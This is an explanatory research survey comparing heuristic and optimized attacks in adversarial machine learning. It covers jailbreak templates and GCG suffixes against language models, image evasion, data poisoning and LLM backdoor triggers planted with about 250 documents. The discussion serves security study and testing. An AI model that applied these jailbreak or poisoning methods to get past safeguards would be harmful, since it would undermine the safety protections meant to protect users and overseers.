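# Why cheap heuristic attacks often match optimized ones in machine learning security

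## Cheap attacks, optimized attacks and what it means for them to match

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against them. Most of its well-known attacks use optimization. The attacker chooses a number that measures how badly the system is failing and repeatedly adjusts the attack to increase it. This can take a lot of computation and often requires a copy of the model's weights (its internal parameters). Yet attacks that involve no optimization, such as pasting a coloured square into some training images, turning a photograph on its side or copying a prompt from a forum, often have about the same success rate. The reasons matter to anyone deciding which attackers a system should withstand or how to spend a testing budget.

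*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares a heuristic attack with an optimized one on the same language models. The heuristic attack, JailBroken, puts the harmful request into one of eight stock templates chosen at random, such as a role-play framing, an order not to refuse or a simple text encoding. The optimized attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a suffix of twenty meaningless tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) to the request and tests 128 altered versions of the suffix at every step. Each attack got ten steps per request, so GCG could test 1,280 suffixes while JailBroken sent at most ten prompts. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, both attacks succeeded on 99% of the 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. On the version with seven billion parameters, JailBroken succeeded on 94% and GCG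 on 73%.

The templates may be as good as the search, or the experiment may have stopped the search too early, so it would be hasty to conclude that the algorithm is useless. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives GCG's usual run as 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 suffixes, which is two hundred times as many as this experiment allowed. To decide between the two explanations, we first have to define "cheap" and "match".

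### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

An attack is heuristic if the attacker builds it from a fixed rule, a template, a random change or a human guess, without solving an optimization problem on the target. The target is the model or complete system under attack, including any filters around it. An optimized attack repeatedly adjusts its input or data to improve a score computed from the target or from a stand-in. Best-of-N, a borderline case, sends random variations of a prompt, with scrambled letters or odd capitals, until one succeeds. It is heuristic however many tries it makes, because no try influences the next. PAIR is also borderline because it uses no gradients, but it counts as optimized because a second language model rewrites the prompt based on the target's last answer.

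*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker changes an input so that the finished model gets it wrong, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera system takes it for a speed limit sign. Poisoning happens before or during training, as when someone uploads mislabelled photographs to a site where a company gathers its training images. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) further divides poisoning by whether the attacker wants to make the model worse in general, make it fail on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a particular pattern. Optimized poisoning is laborious because, to score each candidate set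 of bad data, the attacker has to work out how a model would turn out after training on it.

Language models brought two more terms. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse, such as a forbidden question dressed up as dialogue for a novel. Here the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user is the victim: a web page contains hidden instructions, and an assistant that reads the page follows them and forwards the user's mail. (NIST calls this case *indirect* prompt injection.)

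Attacks also depend on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute gradients, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model can. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, like a customer using a commercial chatbot. A gradient lists how fast the model's error would rise if each number in the input increased slightly. For a photograph, it shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error.

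An attacker without a commercial model's weights can still use gradients by running the search on a downloaded surrogate model and sending the result to the commercial one. How well these attacks transfer varies widely. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG, reported that suffixes found on small open models had success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude. Three years later, Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, where it succeeded on 99% of requests. The same suffixes succeeded on 15% when moved to the newer and larger Qwen3-8B.

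A threat model states what attackers want, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) gives a fairly complete one. The attacker sends a single message and cannot remove the provider's standing instructions or write the start of the model's answer. The message must get past a filter that rejects text full of improbable word pairs, and the threat model also counts the computation used to write the message. These details change results. On the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, an attack that improves a suffix by random search succeeded on 82% of requests when there was no filter. The filter stopped practically all of those prompts. The researchers then rebuilt the attack to use only common word pairs, and its success rate recovered to 63%. An attack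 designed or tuned against a particular defence in this way is called adaptive.

### Three things that "cheap" can mean

Computation is the easiest resource to count. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication, because it does not depend on the hardware. By the standard approximation, a model with N parameters uses about 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens, and working backwards through the model to get a gradient takes about 4NL more. A seven-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 3.5 trillion FLOPs to write a 250-token answer.

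Access to the target is a separate constraint. The weights may be impossible to get, and commercial providers limit the rate of queries and suspend accounts that send too many suspicious ones. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts calls to the target separately from calls to the attacker's own helper model. ReNeLLM, in which a helper model rewrites the request and nests it inside a scenario, used an average of 3.9 target calls per request across five models, while Best-of-N used 42.5. But Best-of-N has no helper model, and ReNeLLM may call its helper repeatedly before it sends the target anything. Which attack is more practical depends on whether the attacker runs short of accounts or processors first.

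Results tables rarely include human skill and time. Zou and colleagues presented GCG partly as a way to avoid the "substantial manual effort" that hand-made jailbreaks took. Once somebody has written a good template, though, anyone can copy it, and a count of FLOPs leaves out the effort of writing it. In the comparison between JailBroken and GCG, the JailBroken templates came from a 2023 paper and drew on tricks that people had already worked out, whereas GCG started every request from twenty exclamation marks. That difference is unimportant to an attacker, who can reuse the templates, but it matters when judging whether algorithms find new attacks better than people do. New human attacks also take effort. To get them against recent defences, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

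Researchers disagree about how to measure an attacker's budget. Ehghaghi et al. prefer FLOPs because they can be converted into energy, processor hours and money, and because they put gradient steps and helper-model calls on one scale. He et al. object that outsiders cannot compute FLOPs exactly for a closed model, and that a single total hides which resource ran out. Both approaches seem reasonable for the attacker each group has in mind, since rate limits constrain a customer but not someone who has downloaded the weights. Neither approach includes the cost of human labor.

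### A gradient need not be expensive

It is tempting to hear "gradient-based" as "expensive", and image classifiers show why that is a mistake. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, define an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies within a small distance ε of a normal input x and yet gets a different answer from the model f:

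d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′)

The quickest way to look for one takes a single step. Compute the gradient of the model's loss L (its measure of error) with respect to the image, keep only the plus or minus sign for each pixel, and move every pixel by ε in that direction. With y as the correct label, this is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does the same thing in several smaller steps, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) adopted it as a reliable adversary for training and testing. Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign. Then comes the projection: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. A pixel that begins at 100 may go to 102, 104, 106 and 108. There it stays, however long the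 gradient keeps pointing upward, though it can turn back if the sign flips. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" comes from writing the same thing as a descent on the negative of the loss.)

PGD takes little compute. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) reports that the original experiments used between 7 and 100 steps. If each step takes as much compute as three ordinary classifications, one for the forward pass and two for the gradient, the longest run takes about as much as classifying 300 images. PGD is still a strong attack. Runs from many random starting points ended at similar levels of error, so its inventors argued that no other attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. A person would struggle to match it by hand, because even a 32 by 32 pixel image contains 3,072 colour values, and they would have to guess the right direction to change each one. Nasr and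 colleagues say that PGD is computationally light and far more effective than any human at breaking defences of image classifiers.

They reach the opposite conclusion about text. Gradient attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning, and expert humans routinely outperform them. Part of the problem is that text is made of whole tokens, so an attack can't change a word slightly the way it can slightly brighten a pixel. The gradient only provides candidate replacements, and the algorithm has to run the model on each one to measure its effect. This is why GCG runs a quarter of a million trials for a twenty-token suffix.

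*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) supports this reading with a comparison within one kind of model, which takes in both images and text. It compares a gradient search over the image with GCG on the text. Both needed around 100 steps for a success, but the image search succeeded more often and used roughly a third of the computation, even though it had 1,024 image tokens to adjust and GCG had twenty text tokens. So the computation an optimized attack needs depends heavily on what the attacker can change, and a finding about cheap attacks on chatbots may not apply to image classifiers.

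### When two attacks match

The attack success rate at a stated budget, S(B), is the share of attack goals on which an attack succeeds within a budget B. He and colleagues measure B in calls to the target and count a harmful request as a success if at least one of the first B answers fulfils it. S(B) never falls as B grows, because a success within ten calls is also a success within a hundred.

A heuristic attack A then matches an optimized attack O at budget B if

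S_A(B) ≥ S_O(B) − δ

on the same target and under the same constraints, where δ is a small margin, say five percentage points, that the tester fixes beforehand. A margin much smaller than that would be hard to defend. With 100 requests and a true success rate of 80%, luck alone typically moves the measured rate by four points.

The clause about constraints matters because extra attempts alone can raise an attack's success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines an earlier study of Llama 2 that reported 89% success for a simple attack and 31% for GCG. The simple attack only varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, but it had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. If a single answer has even a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that 392 of them include at least one harmful answer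 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The 89% and 31% therefore measure different things. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that reruns published attacks in the settings of their original papers, also warns that success rates alone are not enough to compare attacks with very different budgets.

Even a fair comparison may not give a single answer. In a hypothetical case, attack A sends ten fixed templates, one per call, while attack O is a search that improves its prompt from call to call. The margin is five points.

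| Calls to the target | A, ten templates | O, search | Does A match O? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | yes |
| 10 | 60% | 20% | yes |
| 100 | 60% | 62% | yes |
| 1,000 | 60% | 90% | no |

A's curve goes flat after ten calls because all its templates have been used. O's search starts badly but keeps improving, and the curves cross somewhere between 10 and 100 calls. The result of the comparison therefore depends on the budget. A tester who stops at 100 calls finds that templates do as well as search, while one who continues to 1,000 finds that search wins easily.

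The result also depends on whether the budget is measured in calls or in computation. Suppose each of O's calls also needs nine runs of a helper model as large as the target, so that it uses ten times as much computation as one of A's. If both attacks get the computation of 1,000 plain calls, O can make only 100 calls and reaches 62%, while A reaches 60%, so the "no" in the last row becomes a "yes".

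Real curves also cross, though not always in that direction. On Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, He and colleagues compared Best-of-N, which tries random variations of a prompt, with TAP, an optimized attack in which a helper model grows a tree of rewritten prompts and prunes the weak branches. TAP led 60.5% to 43.5% after five target calls, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% after a hundred.

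By the same definition, JailBroken matched GCG on the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 when GCG ran for ten steps. JailBroken also needed less access, since its templates don't require the model's weights. The experiment does not show whether it would still match GCG after 500 steps.

When a heuristic attack does match an optimized one, there are five candidate explanations. Models may learn any simple, consistent pattern in their training data so readily that a poisoner gains little by refining it. Mistakes may be so common near ordinary inputs that a crude search, such as trying a handful of rotations, finds one. The algorithms that search over text may be poor. Success may come mostly from repetition, as when a plain prompt is sent a thousand times. Or the comparison may be flawed, with targets so weak that any attack succeeds or budgets that favour one side.

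More than one of these explanations can be true. The evidence for easily learned patterns comes from poisoning, the evidence for common mistakes comes from evasion, and the evidence for the rest comes mostly from jailbreaking. The explanations also lead to different predictions. A better text optimizer would put optimized attacks ahead of cheap ones if weak search accounts for today's matches, but it would change little if mistakes are common enough for anyone to find.

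## First explanation: models learn any simple pattern planted in their training data

Image classifiers trained to recognise cows sometimes learn to recognise grass instead. Most of the cows in their training photographs stand on grass, so grass predicts the label, and ordinary training does not distinguish features that happen to predict the label from the ones the designers intended. Such a classifier fails to recognise cows when researchers remove the grass. Relying on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere is called shortcut learning.

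According to the first explanation, a poisoner adds a simple feature that predicts the label. Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on the training data, and a simple predictive feature lowers the loss sooner than a complicated one, so the attacker can expect the model to use it. Refining the feature gains little because the model already learns it almost perfectly. Many patterns work, so one that someone makes up in seconds does about as well as one that an optimizer may spend hours finding.

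If this explanation is right, the perturbations that optimizers find should be simple, and simple perturbations made without an optimizer should do about as much damage. How well these predictions hold depends on the attacker's goal.

### Why optimized poisoning is slow

Suppose an attacker can add a set of poisoned examples D_p to a clean training set D_train and wants the finished model to do badly. The attacker's problem has two levels:

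choose D_p to maximize L(D_val, w*),

where w* is the w that minimizes L(D_train ∪ D_p, w)

Here L is the loss, w is the model's weights, and D_val is a set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the damage. The lower line describes the victim's ordinary training run. The upper line describes the choice made by the attacker, who has to anticipate how that run will end. This is called a bilevel problem because one optimization is nested inside another.

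Poisoned data does damage only by changing the trained weights, and the weights change whenever the poisoned data does. An attacker who wants to compare a thousand candidate poison sets exactly must therefore train a thousand models.

A gradient would replace some of this trial and error, but it is costly for the same reason. By the chain rule, the effect of changing one poisoned example x_p is

∂L(D_val, w*)/∂x_p = ∂L(D_val, w*)/∂w* · ∂w*/∂x_p

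The first factor takes an ordinary backward pass. The second is the amount by which the fully trained weights would shift if x_p changed slightly. At the end of training the gradient of the training loss is zero, and it must be zero again after the change, which gives

∂w*/∂x_p = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L_train/∂w∂x_p

The Hessian, H, contains a second derivative of the training loss for every pair of weights. For a network with ten million weights, H has 100 trillion entries, and the time to invert it exactly grows with the cube of the number of weights. The result is also valid only for the current poison, so the attacker has to retrain after each step before computing the next one.

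Practical attacks therefore approximate the best attack, for instance by following only a few steps of the victim's training. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) reports that one such attack, back-gradient, ran for 2,153 hours, about three months, against a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Unlike PGD, optimized poisoning takes a lot of computation. It may also be far from optimal, so a heuristic that matches it may still be much weaker than the best attack.

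### Making a whole dataset useless

The explanation is strongest for unlearnable data, where the "attacker" is someone protecting their own photographs. Before posting them online, the owner adds faint noise to every photograph but leaves the labels alone, hoping that a company that scrapes them will end up with a useless model.

Researchers had found several ways to compute such noise, some with nearly opposite aims. Error-minimizing noise lowers the training loss, so that the model has nothing left to learn from the picture itself. Another method uses ordinary adversarial examples, which raise the loss but also ruin the model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for what these methods had in common. They gave each piece of noise the label of its picture and fitted a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted pixel values, to the noise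 alone. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this classifier fitted four of the five kinds of optimized noise with 100% accuracy and the fifth with 91.5%, compared with 49.9% for the clean photographs. The optimized patterns were all far simpler than the pictures they were added to.

That could have been a side effect, so Yu and colleagues tested it by building simple noise from scratch, without using a model or the contents of the pictures. Their algorithm assigns each class a different corner of a many-dimensional cube and scatters random points around it, one for each picture. It then turns each coordinate of a point into a square patch of pixels, makes the resulting pattern faint enough to be hard to see, and adds it to a picture of that class.

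A ResNet-18, a common image network, scored 94.7% on CIFAR-10 after training on clean pictures and 13.5% after training on pictures with the synthetic noise, where guessing would score 10%. With six optimized attacks, the same network scored between 6.3% and 56.7%, and only one of them lowered accuracy more than the synthetic noise did. On 100 classes of ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the synthetic noise lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 11.0%. Generating the noise took less than three seconds, while two of the optimized attacks needed about eight hours each on a graphics processor.

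The synthetic noise had a limit on its overall size, whereas several of the optimized attacks had a limit on the change to each pixel. This difference seems unlikely to explain a result so near to guessing.

A planted pattern works only if it is still simple after the victim's usual processing. When Yu and colleagues left out the stretching step and gave every pixel its own random value, the noise was just as easy to separate in principle, but models trained on it kept a high test accuracy. Standard training randomly shifts and mirrors the pictures, which probably scrambles fine-grained noise but not large patches.

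In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) trained only a linear classifier on the pictures, then adjusted the noise in small gradient steps so that the classifier could predict the label from the noise but learn as little as possible from the rest of the picture. This is an optimized attack, since it improves a score computed from a stand-in, but the stand-in is about the simplest classifier there is. The attack took 40.5 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,650 to 54,460 seconds for four attacks that used deep networks, and cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.1% to 12.8%.

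They also checked whether the damaged networks were relying on the noise. They moved noise from one picture to another, so that a photograph of a ship might carry the noise from a photograph of a frog, and counted how often the network gave the label that belonged to the noise. A network trained on their perturbations gave that label for 96% of test pictures. For REM, an optimized method designed to withstand stronger training, the figure was 18%, even though REM also ruined the network. Planted patterns therefore explain some of these attacks better than others.

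Noise that takes little computation can be fragile, but more computation does not reliably make it more robust. When the victim trained on greyscale copies of the pictures, the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues lost most of its effect and accuracy recovered to 82.8%. With the noise from the linear classifier, accuracy stayed at 17.0%. But greyscale also completely undid error-minimizing noise, which takes forty times as long to compute as the linear method. Under JPEG compression at medium quality, the synthetic noise worked better than the linear method, with accuracy at 34.7% compared with 50.9%.

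Everything so far assumes that the owner perturbs all the data. The effect nearly disappears when clean pictures are also available. Yu and colleagues perturbed 80% of CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise and got a model with 86.3% accuracy, while a model trained on the clean 20% alone reached 86.5%. The optimized attacks did no better, leaving accuracies of 86.8% and 88.2%, so the two kinds of noise match here only because both fail.

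Liu and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let α be the perturbed share of the data, η the size of a training step, and L_c and L_u the losses on the clean and perturbed pictures. For a small step, the loss on clean pictures changes by about

−η ∇L_c · [α∇L_u + (1 − α)∇L_c]

In their measurements, the two gradients were nearly perpendicular, so ∇L_c · ∇L_u is about zero and only −η(1 − α)‖∇L_c‖² remains. The perturbed pictures slow the learning from clean pictures without pushing it in the wrong direction. With half the data perturbed, each step makes half the progress, but training still succeeds.

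The owner doesn't need to control the whole dataset, however, as long as nobody else supplies clean pictures of the same class. When Yu and colleagues perturbed every training picture in one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy fell to 2.7% on that class and stayed at 94.7% on the other nine. In a face recognition set with 10,575 people, they perturbed every training picture of 50 of them. The model recognised those 50 people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80% of the time. In an earlier test of the same kind, people protected with error-minimizing noise were recognised about 16% of the time. A person with unperturbed pictures elsewhere on the web could expect much less protection.

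### Planting a trigger

A backdoor needs a pattern that the attacker can reproduce later. The crudest way to plant a backdoor in an image classifier is to paste a small patch, the trigger, onto some training pictures and give them all the label the attacker wants. At test time the attacker pastes the same patch onto another picture to get that label. The patch is a shortcut like the synthetic noise, but it doesn't have to replace the real features of the other pictures, so it is much easier to plant with a small share of the data.

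In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues showed how little poisoned data an attack needs. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, reported the largest experiment of this kind up to then. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Into the text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

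The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 was enough for visible gibberish, and the successful backdoors raised it by more than 200. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. That model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet it needed no more poisoned documents.

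One likely reason the extra clean text did not dilute the attack is that the trigger occurs only in the poisoned documents, so nothing in the clean text contradicts the planted rule. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. They saw the same behaviour in a smaller experiment on fine-tuning, the later and shorter stage of training that teaches a model to act as an assistant. In that experiment, the backdoor made the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

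Souly and colleagues measured how few simple documents are enough to poison a model. They did not test whether carefully optimized documents could do it with fewer. Optimization may well reduce the number, but that would change little for most attackers, since anyone who can get 25 documents into a training set can probably get 250 into it.

The number may not hold in every case. The backdoors were simple, making the model produce gibberish or switch from English to German, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples. In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives later safety training.

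Optimization is more useful when the attacker must hide the planted rule. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) compared attacks on image classifiers in which the poisoned pictures had to keep their true labels and no pixel value could move more than 8 steps out of 255. These limits rule out an obvious patch with a false label. Under them, two optimized backdoor attacks with 500 poisoned pictures succeeded on 1.0% and 2.7% of attempts on CIFAR-10. The first had reached 86% when the researchers recreated its original, more lenient test. Planting a trigger is easy when the attacker can openly pair it with the desired response in the training data, but hard when that is forbidden, even with an optimizer.

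### Degrading a model with extra bad data

Attackers have a harder task when they want a model to do worse on everything and can only add some examples to a clean training set. They have no trigger to use at test time, and the clean examples still teach the model the right answers. The obvious simple method is label flipping, in which attackers copy some training examples and give them wrong labels.

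Against linear classifiers there is a better cheap method. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, call it BetaPoisoning. To damage a classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 0s, the attacker makes an image that looks as much as possible like a typical 4 and labels it 0. More exactly, the attacker picks a point where 4s are densest, estimating the density at x_p from a set of real 4s:

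P(x_p | 4) = average over the real 4s x of exp(−‖x_p − x‖² / h)

where h sets how quickly a real 4 stops counting as near. The poisoned image is a weighted mixture of 15 real 4s (or 30 pictures for CIFAR-10), so the attacker adjusts only 15 weights in place of 784 pixels. BetaPoisoning does climb a gradient, but the score comes from the data and involves neither the target nor a stand-in for it. By the definition used here it is a heuristic attack.

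Cinà and colleagues compared it with attacks that solve the bilevel problem, using 300 or 400 clean training images and adding enough poison to make up 20% of the final set. BetaPoisoning lowered accuracy about as much, and sometimes more. These were the average times needed to make the poison when the classifiers had the stronger of two levels of regularization (a penalty that keeps the weights small):

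| Target classifier | Images | Bilevel attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | digits, 4 or 0 | 123 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression | digits, 4 or 0 | 261 s | 11 s |
| Support vector machine | photographs, frog or ship | 116 s | 7 s |
| Logistic regression | photographs, frog or ship | 16,851 s | 9 s |

BetaPoisoning does not put its points in the best place. In a two-dimensional example, the bilevel solution lies in a far corner of the space, while BetaPoisoning chooses the middle of a class. It still works because a linear classifier's score for an average of several images is the average of their scores. If the classifier recognises every 4 in a mixture, it also classifies the averaged image as a 4, so it can fit the false label only by getting at least one of the real 4s wrong. BetaPoisoning's mixtures are not exact averages, but they are close enough to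 the centre of the class to create much the same conflict. Many such points pull the boundary into the class, and the exact position of each one matters less. The damage was greater with weaker regularization, which lets the classifier fit the training labels more closely.

So the heuristic succeeds here because the model cannot fit what the attacker planted, which is nearly the reverse of shortcut learning. This gives little reason to expect the heuristic to succeed against a deep network, which is flexible enough to fit the mislabelled images as exceptions without changing its predictions for the rest of the class.

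Deep networks resist this kind of attack. Lu and colleagues added poison equal to 3% of the training set and compared how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost to label flips and to their own optimized attack, TGDA. In TGDA, a second network alters training pictures while keeping their labels correct. This attacking network follows an approximation to the full bilevel gradient that avoids building the Hessian, and the victim model takes twenty training steps between the attacking network's updates.

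| Target | Clean accuracy | Lost to label flips | Lost to TGDA | Time for TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 1.1 hours |
| Three-layer network, digits | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 | 15 hours |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 | 75 hours |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 | 162 hours |

On logistic regression, the flips did more than half as much damage as TGDA. On the ResNet-18 they did about a thirty-fifth. TGDA doubled that network's error rate, from about 5% to 10.6%, while the flips hardly changed it. The number of flips was not the obstacle: on the two digit networks, adding as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones cost only 0.1 and 0.07 points. (The flips on the digits followed a fixed rule, so an attacker who chose the wrong labels more cleverly might do somewhat better.)

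Lu and colleagues also tried error-minimizing noise under the same 3% limit. That noise had cut the ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.9% when it covered the whole dataset. As 3% of extra data, it lowered accuracy by 0.19 points, about the same as the flips. A pattern that is very easy to learn does little for this attacker, because the clean test pictures don't contain it.

TGDA took almost a week on eight graphics processors, and the attacker had to know the training data, the model and the training procedure. Even so, TGDA is a clear case of an optimized attack outperforming a heuristic one at the same poison budget.

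An attacker's access can matter more than computing time. In federated learning, many phones train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server, which averages them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compares two attackers in this setting. One flips labels in the data on the phones. The other breaks into the phones and replaces their updates with ones computed by gradient ascent to make the shared model worse. On CIFAR-10, label flipping on 0.1% of the phones lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, while gradient ascent on a tenth as many phones lowered it to 82.9%. On a set of handwritten characters, label flipping lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, and gradient ascent lowered it to 73.4%.

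Optimization does better in these figures, but the two attackers work under different constraints. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the second attacker controls fewer phones because breaking into a phone is difficult. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from using the gradient and how much from the freedom to send any update. Both attacks were also weak against servers that limit or discard unusual updates. Even when the attacker controlled 1% of phones, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings.

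### Misclassifying one chosen input

Some poisoners want the model to misclassify one particular picture and behave normally otherwise. They can't alter the picture at test time, so they can't use a trigger. Inserting copies of the picture with a false label into the training data would probably work, so most research on this goal rules that out by requiring the poisoned pictures to look normal and have their true labels.

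Schwarzschild and colleagues tested four such attacks on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000. Feature collision, which alters the poisoned pictures until the network's internal representation of them resembles that of the chosen picture, succeeded in 1.3% of trials. Two attacks that surround the chosen picture with poisoned ones in the same representation space succeeded in 0.7% and 2.3%. Gradient matching, published as Witches' Brew, succeeded in 26%. It alters the poisoned pictures so that their training gradient points in the direction that would make the network misclassify the chosen picture. It computes this on an already trained network, which avoids retraining at every step.

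The benchmark shows that the choice of attack makes a large difference, which would be surprising if nearly any poison worked. It does not compare a crude attack with a refined one, because all four attacks use optimization. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials in a version of its original test, in 51% after the researchers switched to more usual training methods, and in 7% when they merely mirrored the chosen picture. Its success therefore depends on small details of the set-up, unlike that of a patch that the model learns wherever it appears.

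### Where the explanation holds

Models' tendency to learn simple patterns explains well why heuristic attacks match optimized ones when someone perturbs every example of a class or a whole dataset. It also makes a match plausible for triggers that the attacker can plant openly, though the language-model experiments did not directly compare heuristic and optimized triggers. In both cases, the attacker controls a pattern that predicts the desired answer, and no clean example contradicts it.

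This explanation fails when an attacker must degrade a deep network by adding a small amount of data, because the model still learns the right answers from the clean examples. It also explains little about attacks that try to get one unaltered picture misclassified without using false labels in training. BetaPoisoning, a heuristic attack, is competitive for a different reason, the rigidity of linear classifiers, so its success provides little evidence about deep networks.

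## Second explanation: mistakes are common enough for crude search to find

A model already makes mistakes, so an attacker who changes an input at test time only has to find one near that input. According to the second explanation, this is often easy. Image classifiers get a sizeable share of unusual pictures wrong, such as tilted, shifted or speckled ones. An attacker who is free to change a picture a lot can therefore try a few such changes and keep whichever works. Gradients are useful for finding rare mistakes, but this attacker doesn't need them because common mistakes are enough.

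If this explanation is right, heuristic attacks should match optimized ones when the attacker may make large changes and fall behind when the changes must be small.

### Rotating and shifting photographs

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, attacked image classifiers by rotating each picture by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to about 10% of its size. Two of their attacks were heuristic. One tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift, and the other, grid search, worked through a fixed list of 775 combinations (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical ones). The optimized attack started from a random combination, computed how the loss would change with the angle and the two shifts, and took 200 steps in the direction that increased the loss.

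The table gives the percentage of test pictures that ordinary classifiers still got right.

| Pictures | Unchanged | One random change | Ten random tries | Gradient search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |

Ten random tries did more damage than 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. On the two sets of photographs, gradient search did about as well as a single random change. It starts from a random change, so following the gradient added almost nothing. Grid search beat gradient search without using much more computation. It took 775 classifications, while 200 gradient steps took the equivalent of about 600, counting each step as three.

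Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift to see what had gone wrong. The plots for photographs have many low peaks, and a search that only goes uphill stops at the nearest one. The plots for digits have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. PGD does not have this problem when it changes pixels, since its runs end at similar levels of loss wherever they start. This is probably because some direction usually still leads up when there are thousands of pixels to adjust, while a search over only an angle and two shifts easily gets stuck. Having so few things to adjust also makes a grid possible, whereas a grid with just two values for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture would have 2³⁰⁷² entries.

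The comparison is a little unfair to gradient search, which was run from only one starting point. Had it been run from ten random combinations, counting any mistake found along the way, it could not have done worse than ten random tries. Most of its success would still have come from the random starts, though. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found grid search to be the strongest attack of this kind. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly more, so a coarse grid misses few of the mistakes that a finer one finds.

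These mistakes are common but unevenly spread across pictures. One random change left 61% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified. If every try had the same chance of success on every picture, ten tries would leave 0.61¹⁰, or less than 1%, but they actually left 20%. Some pictures fail under a fifth or more of the combinations in the grid, so a handful of guesses is enough to find a mistake. Most fail under only a few combinations, and for those the attacker needs the full grid.

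Rotating a picture can push its corners out of the frame, so the classifiers might have failed because part of the object was missing. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by adding a black border wide enough to keep everything in view and training new classifiers on the bordered pictures. Grid search still lowered accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

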